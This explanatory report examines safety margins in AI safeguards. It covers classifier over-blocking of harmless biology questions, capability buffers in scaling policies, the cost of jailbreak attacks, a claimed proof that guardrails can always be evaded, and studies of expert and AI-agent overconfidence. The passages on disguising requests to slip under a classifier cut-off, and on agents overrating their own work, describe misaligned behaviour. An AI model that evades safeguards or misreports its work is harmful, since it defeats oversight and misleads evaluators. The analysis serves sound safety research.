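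A large safety margin can block ordinary users' harmless questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, the day after the launch, the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" It soon began answering the question normally. Anthropic defends the choice on the grounds that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

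In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, among other subjects. Anthropic says the reduction came from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. If so, the smaller margin may protect as well as the old one did, just as a factor of safety of 1.5 with 10% variation protects as well as one of 2.5 with 20% variation.

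But that holds only for requests like the ones the developer used to measure the variation. Suppose that in the earlier example, a better classifier halves both standard deviations, to 0.5. The developer could then raise the cut-off from 1 to 2.5, still miss only 0.13% of undisguised harmful requests, and block almost no harmless ones. But if an attacker can still lower the score of a harmful request by 2 points, 84% of disguised requests would get through, compared with 16% before, because a smaller drop in score now takes a request below the cut-off.

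Nothing suggests that this happened to Fable 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and dual-use research. But it doesn't give either version's miss rate, for disguised or undisguised requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the update made the classifier less robust.

It has not published a size for the margin either. "Much larger" compares Fable 5 with earlier models whose margins are also unpublished, and the 85% is a change from an unstated starting point. A more useful disclosure would give the share of a fixed set of harmless requests that the classifier blocks and the share of disguised harmful requests that it misses, both at the chosen cut-off and at one or two others. Readers could then see how much protection each additional false refusal adds. Attackers could probably learn little from these figures that they couldn't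 learn by trying.

### Acting before a model becomes dangerous

Developers have also tried to leave a margin in capability by strengthening safeguards before a model can do serious harm. They can't test a model continuously during training, so it might pass a danger threshold between tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, set a safety margin in *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and aimed to design the tests to give a warning by the time a model reached one sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next, or two thirds of the dangerous level, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5.

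A safety factor of 1.5 may be ample or far too small. If a model became dangerous with a third less effective compute than Anthropic expected, that would use up the remaining margin. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do, and it added a test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.

The buffer was also hard to turn into a test. To check whether a model could act autonomously, Anthropic proposed five example tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks set off the warning. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative threshold that would provide the buffer. But the buffer was defined as a multiple of compute, and converting a share of tasks into a multiple of compute would take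 results from several generations of models. Under the policy, if a model set off the warning but proved not to be close to dangerous, Anthropic would design new tests before it continued training.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Instead, the company would informally estimate how further training and research might improve a model, and argue that the model was far enough from each threshold. It also doubled the interval for testing later improvements to six months, because teams working to the shorter interval had put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

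The July 2026 version contains no numerical buffer. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophes, but doesn't specify how. One threshold does allow Anthropic to act early. Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as having reached a critical level if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI's own contribution could plausibly explain. How early it can act depends on the quality of its forecasts.

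Removing the number was defensible, because a sixfold buffer with no evidence about its accuracy would have been overprecise, and Anthropic published its reason for dropping it. But outsiders could have checked whether the company kept to a sixfold buffer. An informal estimate can shrink from one model to the next without anyone outside noticing, particularly if a delay would be expensive.

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), promising to design early-warning tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached a critical capability level. It also said it would test more often, or move the level that sets off an alert, if rapid progress made the buffer too small. In an update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) says that it continues to apply safeguards before models reach particular critical levels. In April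 2026, it added another kind of level, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some subjects. Applying safeguards early creates a margin, but "before" doesn't specify whether that margin is a week or a year.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, contains the most detailed official requirement for a margin. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Measure 4.1 requires companies that sign to set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them "incorporating a safety margin".

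The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the source of the risk, the assessment, and the effectiveness of the safeguards. The source of the risk may change because a model may become more capable after the company has assessed it. For the assessment, the Code's examples of what to consider are that evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The safeguards may become less effective because somebody might circumvent them or switch them off. In engineering terms, these are uncertainties in demand, measurement and capacity.

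The phrase about historical accuracy is potentially the most useful part, because it bases the margin on how wrong earlier estimates were. Suppose a company reviews ten estimates of attack success rates and finds that in nine cases the rate in later, harder tests was at most four times the estimate. If it wants to be about 90% confident that a new safeguard's true rate is below 2%, it should accept the safeguard only if the measured rate is 0.5% or less. A company whose estimates had never been off by more than a factor of 1.5 could use a smaller margin and accept a measured rate of 1.3%.

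Developers rarely publish the estimates that this calculation needs, but the Code may help create a record. It requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Regulators could later compare these estimates with the actual dates.

However, Measure 4.1 sets no minimum size for the margin and gives no formula for calculating it, and it lists historical accuracy only as an example of what a company might consider. Companies must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to publish that report, so the regulator may know much more than the public does.

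There is some evidence that companies don't yet do what the Code asks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on how developers manage serious risks. It reports that developers who apply capability thresholds "often fail to incorporate safety margins" of the kind that regulators require. It treats this as a failure to implement an accepted practice, not as a scientific disagreement. But "often" is an overall judgement, and the paper doesn't give a count of how many policies include a margin.

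In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But a company can't tell how large its margin is until it has defined what level of risk is unacceptable, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

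These scores may make companies look less careful than they are, because Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written commitments rather than what they do. A review of thresholds in written policies could easily miss Fable 5's blocking margin, for example, which was a real precaution with a commercial cost. The benchmark is also demanding, since it comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that adopted, for every criterion, the best commitment found in any of the twelve policies would still score only 54%.

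### Making attacks too expensive

A developer who accepts that some attack will eventually work can still try to make it too expensive to find. The factor of safety is then the cost of finding a working attack divided by what an attacker can spend. Anthropic says that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but it gives no amount. FAR.AI has published estimates in dollars, but its estimates for a single model and subject varied about fortyfold depending on the method of calculation.

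Such large uncertainty can use up a margin that looks generous. Costs and budgets tend to be wrong by multiples rather than by a few per cent, so it makes sense to calculate the reliability index from their logarithms:

β = log(typical cost / typical budget) / √(*s*_C² + *s*_B²)

Here *s*_C and *s*_B are the standard deviations of the logarithms of cost and budget. Suppose that an attack typically costs ten times what an attacker can spend, and that one standard deviation is a factor of three for each quantity. Then β is about 1.5, and the chance that an attacker can afford an attack is 7%. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 instead, the chance falls to about one in 34,000. A tenfold margin with the larger uncertainty is only slightly safer than the beam's factor of 1.5 with 20% variation.

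Three other features of AI make a cost margin fragile. The margin has to hold against the best-funded attacker, not just a typical one, and money may hardly constrain a government. Attacks also become cheaper as computing and automated search improve. If the cost halved every year, a tenfold margin would disappear in a little over three years. Finally, the cost of discovering an attack protects a system only until somebody finds one and shares it. Others can then use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

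An estimate based only on computing costs can make a safeguard look weaker than it is, because a real attacker may also need expertise, new accounts after each ban and a way to check whether a dangerous answer is correct.

### The margin of a cipher

Cryptographers have a better way to measure how far a system is from failing. The widely used cipher AES-128 scrambles data in ten similar steps, called rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the *security margin* is the difference between ten and the largest number of rounds they have broken so far.

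By 2000, researchers had found attacks on seven rounds that were faster than trying every possible key. In 2013 Derbez, Fouque and Jean published a much more efficient attack, but it still covered only seven rounds and would have needed an impossible amount of computing, just under 2^100 steps. Leurent and Pernot improved another attack in 2021, again on seven rounds. As of that year, then, three of the ten rounds remained, a factor of about 1.4. (An attack from 2011 does cover all ten rounds, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key, so cryptographers don't usually count it against the margin.)

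Two decades of public attempts have failed to break another round, so the factor of 1.4 has a track record behind it, even though it sounds no better than the beam's. Under Measure 4.1, companies should consider this kind of historical accuracy. The record doesn't guarantee anything, since one new idea could reduce the margin by a round or more, and the count includes only published attacks.

AI safeguards have no equivalent of rounds, but an evaluator could adapt the method, for example by attacking a classifier at several cut-offs, from very lenient to the one in use, and reporting the strictest at which attacks still succeeded. If attacks succeeded only at the most lenient cut-offs, that would be better evidence of a margin than a single test in which every attack failed. Repeating the test the next year would also give warning if attackers were getting closer to beating the cut-off in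 use.

The comparison has limits. Each additional round makes the known attacks on a cipher enormously harder, but nobody has shown that a stricter cut-off makes jailbreaks predictably harder. AES also hasn't changed since it was adopted in 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence about it. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers within weeks of the launch, and each change makes earlier tests a little less relevant.

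### Does a proof rule out a complete defence?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If so, developers can't eliminate jailbreaks and can only make them harder to find. The most important safety margin would then be the effort needed to find one.

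Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
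2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for some forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that outputs them is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this for a particular prompt. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits. It would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction.

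So the checker can't prove the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The statement that the checker can't prove is about how long a program must be to output the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block the prompt without determining that length, and the prompts in the argument are by definition ones that the policy blocks. A finite filter that refuses everything is a counterexample, because no prompt gets past it, though nobody would want to use it. A stronger theorem would have to show that any filter that lets enough useful requests through must also let through some harmful ones.

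Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle, but he points out that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

The practical claim may well be right anyway. He also argues that people can express the same harmful intent in practically unlimited ways, and experiments support him. By the end of 2025, British government testers had jailbroken every model they tried. But this evidence only covers existing safeguards, so it doesn't establish a mathematical limit on what future ones could do.

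Even a valid proof that every useful safeguard has a weakness would not show how hard the weakness is to find. An attacker might find a successful prompt after ten attempts, or might need more attempts than all the world's computers could make. Someone who read the theorem as proof that safeguards are useless would therefore badly underestimate them. Vassilev stresses that his argument gives attackers no method for finding weaknesses and that developers can still strengthen their systems.

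Vassilev recommends continually looking for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Updates can raise that cost by making old attacks useless, but they also make old cost estimates out of date. Vassilev also warns that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it. A company's margin can therefore shrink when someone finds a weakness in a competitor's product. Limiting the damage is useful even if the developer has misjudged the cost of an attack.

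## Why do experts state more certainty than their record supports?

Experts in many fields give ranges that are too narrow, partly because people tend to overrate how much they know and partly because organisations can reward confident answers. Neither cause is inevitable, since forecasters with training and regular feedback in one large competition were right almost as often as they expected to be. For people who evaluate AI safeguards, some likely causes of overconfidence are well documented and others are plausible guesses.

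The problem bears directly on safety margins, which will be too small if evaluators underestimate how wrong they could be.

### What expertise improves

In the 1970s Mary-Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it, according to Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006).

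If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened only once in 128 times. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled all seven. Accounts of the experiment also differ. A slide by the engineer Gregory Baecher, in Texas A&M University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021), labels the ranges "95% bounds", which would make the result much worse for the engineers.

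The embankment experiment did not compare the engineers with amateurs. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, people gave a low and a high figure that they were 90% sure the answer lay between.

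On questions about percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, experts' ranges contained the correct answer 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%. The experts knew more, and their ranges were centred closer to the truth. But on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, which cancelled most of the benefit.

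People may prefer narrow ranges because they are more informative. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's selling price, one from $480,000 to $520,000 and the other from $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, but many people would still consider the narrow one better. An evaluator who says that an attack success rate lies between 1% and 40% may similarly be correct but get little credit.

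Audiences also expect too much of experts. The researchers asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. These students expected experts' ranges to contain the answer about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48% of the time. Their prediction was nearly right for novices but far too high for experts.

These experts knew the subject but did not estimate such figures as part of their jobs. Professional auditors did much better in an earlier study that McKenzie and colleagues describe. The auditors' 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide. The researchers had given the auditors detailed training beforehand, so it isn't clear how much of their better performance came from experience.

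### Two thousand security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest public study of national security professionals, found severe overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials considered 90% likely were true only 58% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

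Friedman graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Saying 90% about statements that are true 58% of the time gives a score of 0.346, while saying 58% gives 0.244. Answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their excess certainty cancelled its value.

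The wording of a question also affected the answers. For 280 questions, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%, so officials leaned towards whichever statement they were given. Evaluators might likewise rate a safeguard as more robust if asked how likely it is to hold than if asked how likely it is to fail. That is only an inference from another subject, but it would be easy to test.

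Survey answers are quick intuitions, and experts' confidence can be quite different in considered professional work. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were systematically *under*confident. In another study, 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were very overconfident at first but improved over time.

Overconfidence can also be pessimistic. Yudkowsky cites a 1981 study of doctors who examined 1,531 patients with a cough. The doctors gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Perhaps the doctors leaned towards the diagnosis because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating a cough too seriously. For a similar reason, an AI evaluator could be too sure that a safeguard will fail. Calibration studies therefore give good reason to expect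 safety claims to be too certain, but weaker reason to expect them to be too favourable.

### Trick questions and trained forecasters

Some of the overconfidence in these experiments may come from the choice of questions. People often judge which of two cities is larger by which one they have heard of, and this usually works. A quiz writer who picks pairs with surprising answers will make them look overconfident, even if their confidence matches their accuracy on the comparisons they meet in ordinary life. Difficult questions also generally produce more overconfidence than easy ones, and Friedman's officials found theirs difficult. This objection applies less to the comparison between experts and novices, because both groups answered the same questions.

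With safeguards, however, attackers really do choose the trick questions, so good calibration on typical requests may not carry over to theirs.

A forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency provides better evidence that overconfidence can be corrected. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made about world events over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

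The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. The table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Working alone | Working in a team |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| One hour of training | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Training mainly made people less confident. Working in teams, where members explained their forecasts and criticised each other's reasons, mainly made them more accurate. Even so, forecasts that people called absolutely certain came true only 84% of the time, and people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one.

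AI evaluators rarely work under such favourable conditions. The tournament's questions had clear answers, usually within a year, and forecasters regularly saw their scores. A claim that a safeguard is "robust" may never be clearly confirmed or refuted, and the developer may change the safeguard before anybody can check. The organisers also avoided events they thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, so good calibration in the tournament is little evidence that the same people could distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Baecher checked 65 of his own judgements and found that he had been overconfident. He believes that calibration can be learned, but advises never asking experts for the probabilities of rare events.

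A short warning helps less than the tournament's methods. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a note, which took about two minutes to read, on how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Lower scores are better, so the warning clearly helped, but the officials who read it would still have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

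### A thousandfold disagreement at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. An investigation found that NASA had officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches, despite strong evidence that the risk was higher (Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun, 2024). The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, reported in an appendix to its report that this figure came from management, while working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100. At management's rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

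The flight record could not settle the disagreement at the time. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, the chance that the first 24 would all be safe was 79%. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If management had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

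The accident began with a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the erosion reached the full radius, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. The erosion showed that engineers did not understand what was happening in the joint, so they had no basis for predicting that it would stop at a third next time. He also criticised the argument that a risk was acceptable because earlier flights had survived it.

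Estimates within one programme differed a thousandfold between engineers and managers, which a bias shared by all people would not by itself explain. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding the programme, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Calibration training would have done little in the first case, because the managers would already have known that the figure was wrong. It might have helped in the second, but talking to the engineers would probably have helped more.

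Engineers' estimates also differed from each other. Feynman reported that the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at a NASA centre put it at 1 in 300. The manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than NASA's engineers, though less optimistic than NASA's management.

In most calibration experiments, people gain nothing by sounding sure, so their mistakes are probably errors of judgement. A researcher could separate such errors from organisational pressure by asking the same people in an organisation for a public estimate and a confidential one, and rewarding accuracy on the confidential one. A large gap between the two would suggest pressure. We can't tell from *Challenger* alone how common such pressure is, because people investigate organisations after disasters and seldom after years of accurate forecasts.

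### What could make AI evaluators overconfident?

There is more direct evidence for reliance on static attacks than for any other possible cause of overconfidence among AI evaluators, because the re-tests of published defences documented both the practice and its consequences.

Another likely cause is that developers stop looking for problems once a defence appears to work. This is mostly an inference, because papers describe the finished defence and seldom the earlier versions and tests. But a developer could overstate a defence's robustness this way without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a filter, each of which attackers can beat 10% of the time, and tests each on a different set of 100 requests. The lowest attack success rate in those tests will be about 5.7% on average. If the developer keeps that version and reports its result without a new test, the published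 rate will be little more than half the true one.

Commercial deadlines clearly affect testing, as the shrinking access for outside testers shows. Deadlines may also make people overstate their certainty, but this is an inference, since a tester who has only two days could report a wider range instead. Time pressure can even lead to more caution, as it did when Fable 5 launched with strict biology classifiers.

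Finally, people may read "none found" as "none exists". FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.5 poorly predicted what specialists could do, but FAR.AI warns against this reading. The mistake may be more common among readers who see only the headline number. At NASA, by Feynman's account, decision-makers accepted a run of safe flights as evidence that the next one would be safe.

Researchers could measure some of these effects by giving evaluators identical test results and telling a random half that the product launches next week. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) also suggests research on biases and ways to reduce them.

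### Experts on the risks of AI

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) examined whether experts on AI risk sensibly adjust the ranges they give for their estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI systems of different abilities would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's data and demand payment. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated each quantity again.

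The researchers reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should usually be less certain and give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were much less certain when they disagreed with their colleagues, while at least one hardly took the disagreement into account.

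The nine experts' estimates are weaker evidence than the calibration studies because nobody knows the true values. All nine could be far off, and one who disagrees with the others may be right and have good reason to be confident. The estimates also concern the danger from misuse rather than the strength of any safeguard, so they don't show how well evaluators judge robustness.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did and gave more certain answers. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because five versions of one model are likely to share its mistakes. A company that replaced its human experts with such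 a panel would probably get lower and more confident estimates of risk, without knowing whether they were more accurate.

### AI agents that judge their own work

AI agents now do a growing share of evaluation, and they can be more overconfident than the people in these studies. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the work would succeed. It saw the finished code in one version of the experiment and only the first part of the run in another.

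| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Average estimate three quarters of the way through | Average estimate for finished code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

The agents were less confident about unfinished work, and Claude's average estimate was too low. But their estimates were about as low for runs that would succeed as for runs that would fail, so the lower estimates did not help identify the failures. Agreement between models did not indicate accuracy either. Before any work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct.

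Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, a reviewer with the ordinary instruction gave faulty code an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that part of the program would still omit the required information, and gave it 25%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered estimates almost equally for correct and incorrect code, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better. With the other two models, it lowered estimates more for incorrect code, though those differences could be due to chance.

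These were programming tasks rather than safety evaluations, and all three models are about a year old. The tasks were also hard enough that most attempts failed, and hard tasks tend to increase overconfidence in people and may do the same in models. On easier tasks, the same agents might have looked well calibrated or even underconfident.

If agents are similarly overconfident in safety work, whether they overestimate or underestimate a safeguard will depend on their job. An agent that reviews a safeguard may be too sure that it works, while one that attacks the safeguard may be too sure that the attack succeeded. A developer who relies on the attacking agent's own reports could then think the safeguard is weaker than it is.

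## Which engineering practices correct overconfidence, and do they work for AI?

Nobody has yet shown that a practice borrowed from engineering makes estimates of how robust AI safeguards are more accurate. But some of these practices have a good record in other fields and need little adaptation. The most promising ones score evaluators on questions whose answers soon become known. They require a record of the evaluators' mistakes rather than a history of disasters, and a company could start collecting that record immediately.

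### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to combine experts' estimates that gives more weight to people who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert answers every question with three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The organisers mix the questions they care about with *seed questions*. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or soon will.

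Each expert gets two scores. For the *calibration score*, the organisers count how many true answers fall below the low value, between the low and middle values, between the middle and high values, and above the high value. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert would have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in these four intervals. With *N* seed questions, the distance from this ideal is:

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

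Here *s* is the share of answers that fell in an interval, and *p* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. The *information score* rises as an expert's ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organisers may exclude anyone whose calibration score is too low.

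Suppose that Anna and Ben answer ten seed questions:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below the low value | 1 | 2 |
| Answers between low and middle | 4 | 3 |
| Answers between middle and high | 4 | 2 |
| Answers above the high value | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Ben's ranges are much narrower, but half of the answers lie outside them, so Anna gets 96% of the weight in their combined estimate.

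Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2022) used Cooke's method in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* because the official Dutch models seemed too pessimistic. The models implied that a dike would breach somewhere in the country every few years, which experience contradicts. A government that believed them would spend money strengthening dikes that are already safe enough.

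Twelve experts completed the exercise, which had ten seed questions. One asked how many of 29 dikes that overflowed after a typhoon in Japan had failed (the answer was ten), and another asked for the Rhine's highest flow in the coming December. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about 0.000001 to 0.66. The two best-calibrated experts received 58% of the total weight. The worst-calibrated expert, who also gave the narrowest ranges, received about 0.0002%.

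Weighting made less difference than a reader might expect from these figures. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.64, while a simple average of all twelve experts scored 0.57 and gave somewhat wider ranges. Rongen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which weighting did better than a simple average. With only ten seed questions, luck also affects the scores. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so two equally good experts could easily score 0.12 and 0.66, although a score of one in a million is very unlikely to be bad luck.

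The researchers then asked about the dikes in two ways. When they asked how much water the Rhine would have to carry before at least one dike failed, the answers implied a yearly chance of failure between 1 in 30 and 1 in 17,000. Most were below 1 in 100, whereas the official models gave 1 in 15 to 1 in 100. The experts had useful reference points for this question, such as the 1995 flood, which the dikes had withstood.

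The researchers also asked in detail how individual dikes fail and combined the answers with the official models. The highest resulting failure rate was more than once a year, which can't be right. This happened because some experts, including the two best calibrated, gave wide ranges for the water level at which a dike fails. A wide range includes some chance of failure at levels that occur often, and this dominates the total. An expert can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still greatly exaggerate the risk of a rare failure. The experts hadn't seen what their detailed answers implied, and showing them might have helped.

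Researchers can use the method even when real failures are scarce. Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues (2019), in *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability*, wrote seed questions about imaginary French levees. They described each levee's shape and soil and asked experts for the chance that it would slide when a flood reached the top. They got the answers from a computer simulation that repeatedly drew the soil's strength at random. However, an expert who shares the simulation's mistakes will get a good score.

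Tests that are finished but unpublished are a better source of seed questions for AI evaluators. Organisers could describe a defence, give the success rate of static attacks against it, and ask each evaluator to estimate a range for the success rate of adaptive attacks. The re-test of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues could have supplied twelve such questions before it was published. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI safeguards.

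### Adding up the ways to fail

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident that has never happened by dividing it into steps that engineers know more about. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both techniques to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

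In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed that study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group valued the method but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. For example, the study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, which would make the probabilities too high, but it may also have missed ways for several parts to fail together, which would make them too low. The group was much surer that the study was overprecise, with stated ranges of uncertainty that were far too narrow.

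Carrying uncertainty through the calculation can change the answer substantially. Suppose an accident requires three steps, and the best guess for each is a 10% chance. Multiplying the guesses gives 1 in 1,000. Now suppose each guess has a 90% range from 3.3% to 30%, a factor of three either way.

| | 90% range for the accident | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the three guesses are independent | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 150 | about 2 in 1,000 |
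| All three guesses err in the same direction | 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37 | about 7 in 1,000 |

The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. An evaluator who multiplies best guesses and ignores their uncertainty will therefore understate the expected risk, even if no single guess is biased.

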